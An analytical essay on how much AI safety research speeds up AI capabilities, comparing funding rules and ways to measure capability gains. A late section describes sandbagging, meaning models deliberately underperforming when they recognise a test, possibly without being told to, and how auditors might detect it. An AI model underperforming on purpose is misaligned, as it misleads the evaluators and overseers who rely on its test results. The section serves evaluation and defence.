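| 10 | 100% | 1,000% |

Christiano thought the most important disagreement was over B, which is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities by accident, divided by how much they would if they tried. He thought that others in AI safety would put B at about 1, and often at about 10 for the best alignment work. If B were 1, spillover would be worth thinking about, and if it were 10, it would be a major consideration in choosing projects. A value of 10 sounds absurd unless safety researchers have unusually original ideas about how to build AI, which some people believe. Christiano replied that original ideas have contributed little to recent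 progress compared with spending more on larger models. Where people concerned about safety had sped things up, he thought, they had mostly done so on purpose, as when OpenAI trained GPT-3. He considered such deliberate capability work a much bigger issue than spillover.

### Where the estimate is weakest

The average B can be 0.1 even if a few projects are very harmful. Suppose 99 safety projects out of 100 have no spillover and one has a B of 10. The average is then 0.1, but at an A of 10% that one project does ten times as much harm as good. A rule that blocked it would remove all the spillover while stopping 1% of the projects. Christiano's model therefore supports not worrying about a typical safety project, but it does not show that a funder should never check for an unusually harmful one.

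The model also assumes that safety research is a small part of the field, which might not remain true. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, safety research would get several times as much compute as capability research and, on the project's assumption, would advance capabilities just as much. If progress is proportional to compute, half of all capability progress would then be spillover. The harm would be five times the value of the safety work at a C of 10, and equal to it at a C of 2. C would probably be lower then, however, because safety research would be a larger part of all preparation. A regulator who makes safety research one of the main uses of compute can't rely on an estimate made when it was a small part of the field.

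C has probably risen too. Christiano expected it to rise as more of the world began to respond to AI, and he thought it had once been much lower than 10. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out that human and institutional responses, such as retraining displaced workers, may not speed up as AI does. If C is now 30 and his other upper guesses are right, the harm is 30% of the value of safety work. The work would still be worth doing, but some effort to reduce the spillover would be justified.

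Christiano also argued that avoiding 30% of safety topics would reduce safety output by much more than 30%, because of diminishing returns and because researchers get in each other's way when they crowd into the remaining topics. He guessed that this would be at least two to four times worse than scaling everything down. Crowding alone can't produce so large a loss. If all topics were equally valuable and independent, dropping 30% of them would lose at most 30% of the output, even if the researchers who moved achieved nothing. The loss is larger only if the avoided topics are better than average or if other work depends on them. Christiano may well be right about that, since he believes many kinds of safety progress come from fixing problems that users already have, and such fixes tend to have spillover.

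### Whether small gains grow

Conjecture objected to ignoring small accelerations because AI progress compounds, so a small gain now could become a large one later. In the discussion under *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, the company gave the example of a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment. At 20% growth a year, this would become about $12 billion in ten years.

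The critics replied that what matters is how much sooner a dangerous capability arrives, and that steady exponential growth does not enlarge a head start. Suppose capabilities double every year and a discovery raises them by 10% today. The rest of the field would have needed about 50 days to make the same gain. Ten years later the gap in capability is about a thousand times as large, but every capability level still arrives about 50 days early. This is a good reason to express a limit in days. But the argument holds only if the discovery does not change the growth rate, and it might do so by attracting investors who would otherwise have stayed away.

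Christiano thought that head starts in AI progress tend to shrink, because progress also depends on building chips and training people, which take time however impressive AI looks. He considered it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced now would bring later milestones forward by only half a year. Time close to the arrival of dangerous AI may also be more valuable, because safety researchers then have more realistic systems to study. If a year near that point is worth two years now, losing one year now and regaining half a year later breaks even. Even so, he believed faster progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3.

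### Serial and parallel work

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, rejects the argument that a project is good if it advances alignment more than capabilities. In *A note about differential technological development*, he distinguishes parallel work, which many people can do at once, from serial work, which takes a long time however many people join in.

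In a simplified model, Soares supposes that aligning a very advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 are parallel work, which divides into five-year pieces that different people can do simultaneously. The other 100 are serial work, consisting of four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish. If such an AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. A project that brought it two years closer would be fatal, even if it completed all 900 years of parallel work. Soares thinks that studying the behaviour of existing models is mostly parallel, while developing the right concepts for thinking about minds is mostly serial. He compares this conceptual work to Einstein's on general relativity, which a larger team could not simply have finished sooner.

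Christiano disagreed with Soares's claim that alignment is serial while capability work can be parallelised, and said that Soares had presented no real evidence for it. One reply to Soares pointed out that engineering is much easier to divide up than mathematics, as the rapid technical progress of wartime shows. A defender of the claim answered that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle. Another reader asked whether capability research also has serial parts. If it does, a safety project shortens the time to advanced AI only when it helps with those parts. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives a reason to expect such parts in any research. Two teams that invent the same algorithm are no more useful than one, so doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress only if they can find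 different useful things to do.

Even if we accept Soares's model, it doesn't rule out all research that loses time, because we can use it to estimate the harm and weigh that against the benefits. Losing two years changes the outcome only if the AI would have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now. If it would have come sooner, the serial work would have failed anyway, and if later, there would have been time to spare. For someone who thinks that every date in the next 40 years is equally likely, the chance that the two years are decisive is 5%. That makes losing two years very harmful, but few safety projects lose anything like that much time. Soares's argument is a good reason to choose a high C, and to give more credit to safety work that nobody can hurry.

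### Hendrycks's case for minimal spillover

Dan Hendrycks accepts that the balance between safety and capabilities is the right way to judge a project afterwards. But in an exchange with Christiano after ChatGPT's release, he argued that researchers deciding what to work on should aim for minimal spillover rather than use this balance. He borrowed a distinction from moral philosophy between what makes an act right and the best procedure for choosing one. For example, a gambler may know that a good bet has a positive expected return and still lose less money by never betting.

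Hendrycks's reason is that researchers tend to err in favour of their own projects. The effects are uncertain, companies compete, and there are large rewards for making models more capable. A researcher who wants to do a project can usually find an argument that its spillover will reduce risk in the end. The problem grows with the field, because a rule for thousands of researchers must also work for those with poor judgement. He also thought that a strict limit would do little harm to safety research, since work on transparency, anomaly detection, hidden malicious functions and most resistance to attack had no such spillover. If one of these areas ever became the best way to make models more accurate, capability researchers would take it up in large numbers and safety researchers could move to something else.

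Conjecture likewise demanded an overwhelming case for advancing capabilities in the name of safety, although it was mainly concerned with people who do so on purpose. It added that one group can push ahead without anyone else's agreement, so the most optimistic group tends to decide for everybody. A researcher who had worked on alignment at DeepMind replied that the incentives there were different, because safety researchers were uneasy about contributing to a possible catastrophe and their friends admired them for working on safety rather than capabilities.

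Christiano had two main replies to Hendrycks. The first was that the supposedly safe areas also have spillover if they succeed, because unreliable and dishonest models are hard to sell. Hendrycks, who does not count commercial value as capability, answered that this effect is very small compared with the effect of working on capabilities directly. Christiano's second reply was that he would rather have 10 units of safety progress and 1 of capability progress than 1 unit of safety and none of capability, where a unit of either takes a similar amount of labour. His own model supports this preference. A unit of labour moves a large field less than a small one, so a unit of capability progress cancels only A × C units of safety progress, which is between 0.1 and 1. The first option is therefore worth at least 9 units of safety progress, compared with 1 for the second.

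Christiano is more convincing about what a strict rule gives up, but that doesn't answer Hendrycks's point about judgement. If researchers with a stake in the answer overestimate their safety gains tenfold, the mixed project is worth between 0 and 0.9 units, and the pure project is better if its estimate is sound. How strict a rule should be therefore depends on who applies it. Even a strict rule leaves some room for bias, because researchers can still choose tests that are unlikely to show a capability gain.

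Around the time of GPT-2, the AI researcher David Krueger proposed a study of the trade-off in *Project Proposal*. Safety researchers seemed to agree that they need not worry much about spillover, mainly because somebody else would probably do the same work within six months. Krueger mostly agreed. Each time he had given up an ambitious capability project, he had soon seen others carry it out. But he knew of no systematic study, and he feared that the consensus reflected motivated reasoning and groupthink. He suggested that one to four people spend at most 6 to 24 months writing guidelines for when to worry about spillover and when to drop a project or publish it differently. An estimate of B for each kind of research would be the most useful result, since so much of the disagreement depends on it.

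### Small exemptions and ratios

A de minimis limit requires estimating only how much the project would advance capabilities. It suits a field in which most projects have little spillover and a few have a lot, because staff can pass most applications quickly and spend their time on the rest. Its weakness is that it ignores benefits, so a project with an enormous safety gain fails if it is slightly over the limit, while a nearly useless project slightly under the limit passes.

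A minimum ratio of safety gains to capability gains takes the benefit into account. It is also harder to evade by splitting up a project, since each of ten equal pieces has the same ratio as the whole. But an applicant can evade it by combining unrelated work. Suppose a project brings safety forward by 20 days and capabilities by half a day, a ratio of 40 to 1. The team could add an unrelated piece of capability research worth a full day and still have a ratio of about 13 to 1. A funder should therefore apply the ratio to each part that could stand alone.

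The ratio of safety gains to capability gains needs common units, which don't exist yet. Gaining five points on an honesty test and one on a coding test does not give a meaningful ratio of 5 to 1. The ratio is also unstable when the capability gain is small. If a project brings safety forward by one day and capabilities by between 0.01 and 0.2 days, its ratio could be anything from 5 to 100, so nobody can tell whether it meets a minimum of 10.

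### Weighing each case

In case-by-case weighing, the funder subtracts C times the capability gain from the safety gain. If there are no other costs or benefits, this leads to the same decisions as requiring a minimum ratio of C. But weighing also lets the funder consider other factors, such as whether someone else would soon produce the same spillover or whether the project could help criminals. The funder can also use it to compare two projects that both pass, whereas a ratio alone would rank a tiny project at 100 to 1 above a large one at 50 to 1.

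Gan's model gives some theoretical support for keeping this flexibility. Gan tested what a regulator loses by committing to a fixed division of a company's compute before knowing how well safety research works. The loss was small as long as safety work did not also advance capabilities. When it did, committing early mattered more, because what the regulator learns about this spillover changes which divisions it can accept. The model concerns whole companies, so it supports flexibility for individual grants only by analogy.

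The drawback of weighing safety progress against capability gains is that it relies on estimates of safety progress, which applicants have a strong incentive to inflate. Christiano himself thinks the real dispute about many projects is whether they improve safety at all. A project that doesn't improve safety wastes money even if it produces no capability gains.

### Harm without a capability gain

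Safety work can increase danger without making any model more capable. Suppose a company will release a household robot only if the chance of a serious accident in its first year is below 1%. The chance is now 5%, so the robot stays in the laboratory and the public faces no risk. A safety team cuts the chance to 0.9%, and the company releases the robot. The robot is more than five times safer and no more capable, but the risk to the public has risen from zero to 0.9%.

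In his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger calls this problem the "ditch of danger." Nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system, but a somewhat better aligned one is useful enough to sell and still not trustworthy. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would also fall on people outside the company. Krueger imagines a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With about 8 billion people alive, that is roughly 8,000 expected deaths, and the owner might still deploy the system.

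Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, makes a broader version of the objection. He grants that alignment research reduces some risks, but argues that it makes advanced AI much easier to develop commercially and so brings dangerous capabilities closer. Militaries and criminals can also adapt the same techniques for their own purposes. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises nearly the opposite concern, that without regulation only cautious companies will adopt new safeguards, which will slow them down and let reckless ones take the lead. A single technique is unlikely to have both effects, since Nielsen's argument depends on safety work helping the companies that use it, while the post's depends on it holding them back. The post recommends spending more on policy, ideally without cutting research.

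People may also take more risks when they feel safer. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) recounts the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 finding that American seatbelt laws were associated with more aggressive driving, and *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to AI. But the aggressive driving only partly offset the belts' protection. For safety measures to do more harm than good, something has to make the eventual failure much worse. *AI Safety* (2024) gives the example of a climber who will certainly fall at some point. Chalk for her hands lets her climb higher first, which makes the fall more dangerous. This argument works if the fall is certain, but much safety research aims to prevent the fall altogether.

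Hendrycks warns against taking such worries too far. Any public discussion of AI's dangers might attract investors, and any industry can develop a false sense of security, but neither is a good reason to stop safety work. That seems right as a general policy, but a limit on capability gains does not cover a project whose main harm is making a risky release acceptable. It also does not cover misuse, an unfair burden on cautious companies, or extra revenue, unless the funder counts that revenue as spillover. The weighing clause is the only part that allows a funder to consider these harms, and someone has to think to look for them.

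### Three projects under five rules

Three invented projects show how the clauses differ. Assume that C is 10 and that the funder knows all the effects exactly, which no real funder does.

- The command filter stops a household robot from obeying dangerous commands. It brings safety forward by 3 days and has no effect on capabilities. However, it would lead the robot's maker to release a product that it would otherwise have held back, and the funder judges this to be as bad as losing 5 days of safety progress.
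- The code checker finds hidden flaws in software written by AI. It brings safety forward by 30 days. Developers could also use it to train better coding models, which brings capabilities forward by 1 day.
- The fact set is a collection of questions for testing whether chatbots state falsehoods. It brings safety forward by 0.2 days and capabilities by 0.05 days, because developers could train on the answers.

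The command filter is worth 3 − 5 = −2 days of safety progress, the code checker 30 − (10 × 1) = 20 days, and the fact set 0.2 − (10 × 0.05) = −0.3 days. The last two columns of the table show the total value of the projects each rule would approve, first with C at 10 and then at 40.

| Rule | Command filter | Code checker | Fact set | Total if C = 10 | Total if C = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
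| No limit | Approve | Approve | Approve | 17.7 days | −13.8 days |
| Minimal spillover | Approve | Reject | Reject | −2 days | −2 days |
| De minimis (0.1 days) | Approve | Reject | Approve | −2.3 days | −3.8 days |
| Minimum ratio (10 to 1) | Approve | Approve | Reject | 18 days | −12 days |
| Weighing | Reject | Approve if C is below 30 | Reject | 20 days | 0 days |

No two rules lead to the same decisions when C is 10. Most of the difference in value comes from the code checker. By far the largest loss comes from rejecting it if C is 10, or from approving it if C is 40. The rules based only on spillover do badly when C is 10 but limit the loss when C is 40.

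The de minimis rule allows the fact set because its capability gain is small. But twenty such projects would bring capabilities forward by a day, as much as the code checker, and would produce only 4 days of safety progress, compared with the code checker's 30. A funder who weighed the fact set's safety benefit against its capability gain might make it worth funding by asking the team to keep the answers private. If that cut the capability gain to 0.01 days, the project would be worth 0.1 days and would also meet the minimum ratio.

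Weighing gives the best result in both columns because the example assumes perfect estimates. Suppose the code checker's team reported a benefit of 30 days when the true figure was 5. The funder would approve the project at a C of 10 and lose 5 days. Under the minimal-spillover rule, the funder would have rejected it regardless of its benefit.

### Which rule suits which decision-maker

A funder with expert staff and no stake in selling AI is in the best position to weigh cases. It can use a de minimis limit to approve small projects, weigh only the larger ones, and cap the total spillover from everything it funds. It should also ask every applicant about harms other than spillover, or it will miss the harm in projects like the command filter. A small funder without technical staff would do better to set no numerical limit and firmly refuse to fund capability research, since it could not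 check the estimates that the other rules require.

Hendrycks's argument is strongest for AI companies, because the people who judge a safety project there may profit from its capability spillover. Minimal spillover is a sensible default for these companies, but it needs an exception for projects with a large safety gain. The people who grant exceptions should not be responsible for the company's next model.

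A ratio or a weighing rule would make regulators depend on the companies' own estimates of how much safety the work produces. A de minimis limit avoids that problem, though regulators would have to add up the capability gains from related projects to stop companies from splitting up work to stay under the limit.

When two methods would improve safety equally, individual researchers can follow the minimal-spillover rule with little sacrifice by choosing the one that adds less capability. If the safer method also adds more capability, the researcher should ask someone who gains nothing from the project to estimate the safety and capability gains before work begins.

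## Measuring how much a project advances capabilities

Every rule that limits spillover depends on an estimate of how much a project advances capabilities. A team with a working method can apply it to a model and measure what changes. Converting the result into days of acceleration takes further steps, which add most of the uncertainty. If an idea might matter only years from now, there is nothing to test yet, so a funder has to rely on expert judgement.

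### Testing a model before and after

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure both how much a method improves its safety metric and whether anyone could use the method to increase general capabilities. For the second measurement, they suggest scores that tend to rise with general ability. Their examples in 2022 were accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs to classify, and reward in Atari games. A team working on chatbots today would use tests of reasoning, knowledge and coding.

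To measure a new method's effect on capabilities, the team needs a control, a second copy of the model that gets the same amount of training without the method. Comparing the model before and after isn't enough, because almost any further training changes it. Take the code checker, the invented project that finds hidden flaws in software written by AI. Suppose a coding model solves 40% of the problems in a test. One copy solves 46% after a week of ordinary training, and another solves 48% after the same training with the checker grading its work. The second copy gained 8 points, but only 2 of them came from the checker.

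The team built the checker to find flaws, but this example uses it to train a model. If the team had run it only on finished software, the model that wrote the software would not have changed, and the test would have shown no capability gain. A fair test should therefore include a serious attempt to use the method to improve a model's capabilities. An outside engineer with a fixed budget of time and compute would be a good person to make that attempt.

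Small gains are hard to distinguish from chance variation. On a test of 500 questions, a model that gets about 70% right has a margin of error of 4 points either way, because a different 500 questions might have suited it better or worse. The margin is smaller when two models are compared on the same questions. If exactly one of the two is right on a tenth of the questions, the margin on the difference is about 3 points, which is still too wide to detect the checker's 2-point gain. Narrowing it to 1 point would take nearly 4,000 questions. Training results also vary by chance, so the team has to repeat both training runs several times, which may cost a university group more than the extra questions.

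A test can also be too easy. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't get much above 93% without cheating, and AI companies have stopped reporting the score. A method that made a strong model far more capable might not raise its MMLU score. The team should use tests on which the starting model gets perhaps a third to two thirds of the questions right.

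The opposite error is to count better instruction-following as new ability. A model that follows instructions more closely will do better on any test that requires answers in a particular format, even if it has no new knowledge. Training GPT-3 with human feedback had partly this effect. Researchers can reduce the problem by giving both versions of a model carefully worded questions and a few worked examples.

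Better tests will detect ever smaller gains, just as they came to detect ever smaller amounts of carcinogens in food. A report of "no gain" means little unless the team states the smallest gain its test could have detected. On a test with 500 questions, "no gain" may mean only that the gain was below 3 points.

### Safety tests that mostly measure capability

The safety half of a before-and-after test also has a weakness, because many safety tests reward general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2024) measured how strongly they do so, and used the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

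They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, including MMLU and tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each test's scores to have an average of 0 and the same spread, so that no test would dominate because its scores varied more. They then found the weighted sum of the 12 scores that differed most from model to model, which statisticians call the first principal component. Each model's value for that sum is its capabilities score. Among the models they list, the scores ran from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for the much larger Mixtral 8x22B.

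This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the table, which means that models that did well on one test usually did well on the others. That is some justification for speaking of "general capabilities."

Ren and colleagues next ranked the models by capabilities score and again by score on a safety test, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. This rank correlation is called the test's capabilities correlation. It is 100% if the rankings are identical, 0% if they are unrelated, and negative if more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test.

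AI companies have used both MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena as tests of alignment with human preferences. MT-Bench, in which a language model grades the answers to 80 multi-part questions, had a capabilities correlation of 78.7%. Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers, had a capabilities correlation of 62.1%. The capability tests correlated with each other by 67.5% on average, so MT-Bench tracked general ability more closely than those tests typically tracked each other. Training compute predicted the MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena scores about as well as general ability did, with correlations of 79.8% and 61.5%.

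Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 40% low. They found it hard to guess in advance which safety tests would have a low correlation, and they recommend that anyone who publishes a safety test report its correlation.

These results are from 2024, for models such as Llama 3, and heavier use of reinforcement learning since then may have changed them. The sample was also small. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 40% measured on 26 models is compatible with a true figure from 0% to nearly 70%, and Chatbot Arena's 62.1% with one from about 30% to 80%. Several of the models came from the same families, which makes the real uncertainty larger. The data are good enough to support the finding that MT-Bench largely measures capability, but not to show that a test at 35% differs from one at 45%. As Ren and colleagues point out, a low correlation also doesn't make a test good. A test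 that gave random scores would have a correlation near zero.

A capabilities correlation describes a test across many existing models. It can't show what one project did to one model, as an invented example with five models and two safety tests makes clear:

| Model | Capabilities score | Honesty test | Attack-resistance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | −2 | 40 | 52 |
| Q | −1 | 55 | 80 |
| R | 0 | 50 | 60 |
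| S | 1 | 70 | 45 |
| T | 2 | 80 | 71 |

A funder who looks only at a test's capabilities correlation can misjudge how much a project advances capabilities. The honesty test has a correlation of 90%, and the attack-resistance test has one of 0%. Suppose a team trains model R to admit when it is unsure. Its honesty score rises from 50 to 75 and its capabilities score stays at 0, so the project has no spillover despite the test's high correlation. Another team teaches model S to reason at length about whether a request is an attack. Its resistance score rises from 45 to 75, but the project has a large spillover because the reasoning helps with everything else, raising the model's capabilities score from 1 to 3.

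The table of models still helps in interpreting a before-and-after test. In the example, honesty rises by 9.5 points on average for each extra unit of capability. If a project raised a model's capabilities score by 1 and its honesty score by 10, nearly all the honesty gain would be expected from the capability gain alone. If honesty rose by 25 instead, about 15 points would be progress on safety beyond what the capability gain explains.

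### Converting a gain into days

A 2-point gain on a coding test is weak evidence of how much sooner powerful AI will arrive. To express a gain in days, a funder needs a scale that covers many tests and a record of how fast the best models' scores on it have risen. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is the best-known public scale of this kind.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes a method that gives each model a capability and each test a difficulty, both on one scale, and picks the values that best fit the published scores. A model far above a test's difficulty should get almost everything right, and a model far below it almost nothing. An old model and a new one with no test in common can still be compared through other models that took tests from both periods.

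In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a one-point rise takes about 26 days (365 ÷ 14), so a project that added half a point to the best model's score would bring capabilities forward by about 13 days.

The number of days depends heavily on the trend. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the previous two. Anthropic calculates a version of the index for its own models, partly from internal tests. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a forecasting newsletter's analysis, shows how much the slope of Anthropic's version depends on when one assumes progress sped up. The rate rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8 if the change came with Anthropic's model Opus 4.5, or from 15.7 to 67.4 if it came with the next version, Opus 4.6.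 A one-point gain equals about 24 days of progress at the slowest of these rates and just over 5 at the fastest.

The funder should use the rate of progress it expects from now on, because days of acceleration measure how long the rest of the field would otherwise have needed for the same gain. When progress is fast, a one-point gain equals fewer days of acceleration. Spillover can still do harm in such a period, because each day may matter more.

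Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a deeper objection, that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. A degree Celsius is the same size anywhere on the scale, but nobody knows whether the step from 130 to 131 on the index is as large as the step from 170 to 171. This is a serious problem for claims that AI is improving exponentially. It matters less when gains are measured in days, because converting a score into a date requires only that the scores are in the right order and that the rate is steady over the short stretch in question. The index may still rank models by the wrong thing, since a gain in the ability to automate AI research could matter far more than an equal gain in school mathematics.

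The scores are also too noisy to show small effects. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99, with a range of uncertainty from 151.54 to 158.38. At 26 days a point, that range is about six months wide. The illustrative de minimis limit of 0.1 days corresponds to 0.004 points. Comparing two versions of one model on the same questions removes much of the noise, but not nearly enough to detect a difference that small. The effect wouldn't show up in the overall trend either. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* reports simulations in which detecting even a doubling in the speed of progress took two to three months. A funder can therefore enforce a limit of a fraction of a day only by calculating the project's effect from a larger one that someone has measured.

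### Whether the gain reaches the strongest models

To measure how much a project advances capabilities, a team has to start with the models it can afford, and a technique that improves a small model may not improve the strongest ones. If a team trains an open-weight chatbot on answers written by a better model, the chatbot's scores may rise sharply, but the better model does not improve. A technique that fills a gap in the chatbot's training may also be useless to a company that filled the same gap years ago.

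A gain is more likely to carry over to the strongest models if it does not shrink as models get larger. The team can check this by repeating the test at several model sizes. Suppose the code checker adds 0.4 index points to a small model and 0.2 to one trained with ten times as much compute. If the gain keeps halving with every tenfold increase, and the strongest models use another hundred times as much compute, they would gain 0.05 points, or 1.3 days. If there is a 75% chance that a leading company adopts the checker, the expected acceleration is about 1 day.

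The halving is the weakest assumption in this calculation. The result would be about 8 days if the gain did not shrink at all, and zero if it disappeared in larger models. Testing two model sizes is not enough to distinguish these cases, so a team that can afford only small models should report a range.

How long the acceleration lasts depends on who else is working on the same thing. If another group was three months behind, the field reaches the capability levels of those three months early, and reaches later levels when it would have anyway.

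Another common unit is compute. The compute-equivalent gain of a technique is the factor by which training compute would have to increase for the ordinary method to do as well. To find it, a team trains models of several sizes in the ordinary way and plots their scores. Suppose these models score 50 with one unit of compute, 55 with two and 60 with four. If a model trained with the new technique scores 55 with one unit, the technique's compute-equivalent gain is 2. If the technique also adds 10% to training compute on top of that unit, the net gain is about 1.8.

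This measure suits small teams because it doesn't require a model to be on Epoch's index. It can also be converted into time. Epoch AI's research summary *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, a technique with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.1 matches about 19 days of improvement in methods. But companies also keep buying more compute. If their compute grew fourfold each year (a figure chosen only for illustration), the two trends together would multiply effective compute by 24 each year, and the same technique would match about 11 days of combined progress. Both results assume that the technique works equally well at the largest scale, so it still needs to be tested at several sizes.

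### Asking experts

Some research produces nothing that can be tested for capability gains. When Anthropic's researchers described induction heads in 2022, a before-and-after test would have found no gain, because they had only explained how existing models worked. Other people later drew on that work to design new models.

For such work, a funder can ask several experts with no stake in the project to estimate three things separately: how large the gain would be if a leading company used the idea, how likely that is, and when someone else would have come up with it. These estimates are easier to compare than answers to a broad question such as "How much will this speed up AI?" The experts should write down their answers before discussing them, so that the most confident person doesn't sway the others. Asking separate questions also shows where experts disagree, even if it doesn't settle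 the disagreement. Paul Christiano and his critic, for instance, mostly disagreed about where the new investment after ChatGPT would go and who else would have built RLHF.

The AI Futures Project would have auditors estimate what a company could gain by putting a safety team's discoveries about capabilities into its strongest models. Auditors with full access would know much more than an outside panel about what those models already contain.

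Nobody will ever observe how many days a single idea saved, so experts' estimates are hard to check. A funder can still ask them for probabilities of events that it will be able to see, such as:

- Will an unconnected group publish the same idea within six months?
- Will a leading company say within two years that it has used the idea?
- Will the technique still add at least one index point at ten times the compute?

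The funder can then score each answer by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, the same way a chatbot's stated confidence can be scored. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25, so an expert who averages more than 0.25 over many questions is no help to the funder.

To check the estimated size of the effect, the funder could ask a different panel for a new estimate a few years later, without showing it the original. The second panel would know what had happened to the idea, but it would probably overrate ideas that became famous and would have to rely on what companies had chosen to disclose.

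Rare events are a harder problem for such scoring. If one safety project in a hundred has a large spillover, a batch of 50 will more likely than not contain none, and an expert who predicts no effect every time will have an excellent record. The funder should therefore add older projects whose effects are partly known and ask experts who don't know those cases well to judge them from the original papers. Short time limits on the questions can also miss late effects. A two-year question about induction heads, asked in 2022, would have closed before IBM released its Granite 4.0 models in October 2025.

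### When a team wants the gain to look small

A spillover limit rewards developers for making a capability gain look small, whereas they usually game tests to make their models look better. A team could choose a test that its model has already mastered, stop training early, word the questions carelessly, or give the control copy extra training to narrow the gap. This can happen without bad intentions, since a team that hopes for no gain may run one test, find nothing and stop looking.

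The funder can prevent most of this by choosing the tests and the control before the work begins and by asking for the raw results. The AI Futures Project also recommends keeping some tests private. A private test is harder to train for, whether the developer wants a high score or a low one, but the funder has to pay for new questions whenever the old ones leak.

A developer could also train a model to do badly on purpose when it recognises a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this in tests of AI research ability. They could train the suspect model briefly on research tasks and see how its score changes, because an ability the model already has usually takes little training to bring out. If two models each solve 20% of the tasks, and after 100 worked examples one solves 70% and the other 25%, the first probably had the ability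 all along. The AI Futures Project would also have AI auditors search the developer's research records for signs that it had trained a model to underperform.

Models that can tell they are being tested may underperform without being told to. This would make a before-and-after test especially misleading, since a safety method could change how much a model underperforms. A project that made a model more honest might raise its coding score only because the model stopped underperforming. The brief extra training would also help here, if both copies receive it.

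### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic argued in public about a measure that doesn't use benchmarks. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as an industry-wide measure. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that modern AI mostly draws on the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, so the industry should track how good those predictions are. Eight days later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for AI companies to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

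Researchers measure perplexity after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They show the model text it has not seen and record the probability it gives to each correct next token. The pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

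For the narrow task of comparing two models, loss has two advantages over a benchmark. It is less noisy, because a million tokens of text contain far more information than 500 questions, and it can still distinguish models that would get every benchmark question right. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), Anthropic's reply of 4 December, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, also published Anthropic's own loss curve, but he listed three drawbacks of using loss as the basis for a limit.

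His main objection is that loss does not measure what a model learns after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning that teaches it to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, another reasoning model, but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, which also have roughly equal losses but score 22 points apart. Anthropic's earlier trend was 15.5 points a year, so this gap represents about 17 months of progress that loss does not reflect.

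Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a comic example. A model that never uses the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite. Auditors would notice that trick at once, but they might find it much harder to judge a company that changed its training objective for reasons that could be innocent.

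The third objection is that if a limit covers only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and, according to 凤凰网, has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Besides loss, Kaplan would track overall capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

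Pachocki had anticipated some of this. He proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and Larsen and colleagues note that he named four difficulties: advances can come from outside pretraining, nobody knows the lowest loss that any model could reach on real text, loss is only indirectly related to any specific danger, and companies are hard to compare.

Companies' models are hard to compare partly because they divide text into tokens differently. The LessWrong user Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. For example, two models might both give a word a probability of one quarter. If one treats the word as a single token, its loss per token is 1.39. If the other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its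 loss per token is 0.69. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fairly easily produce a shared set of texts for all companies.

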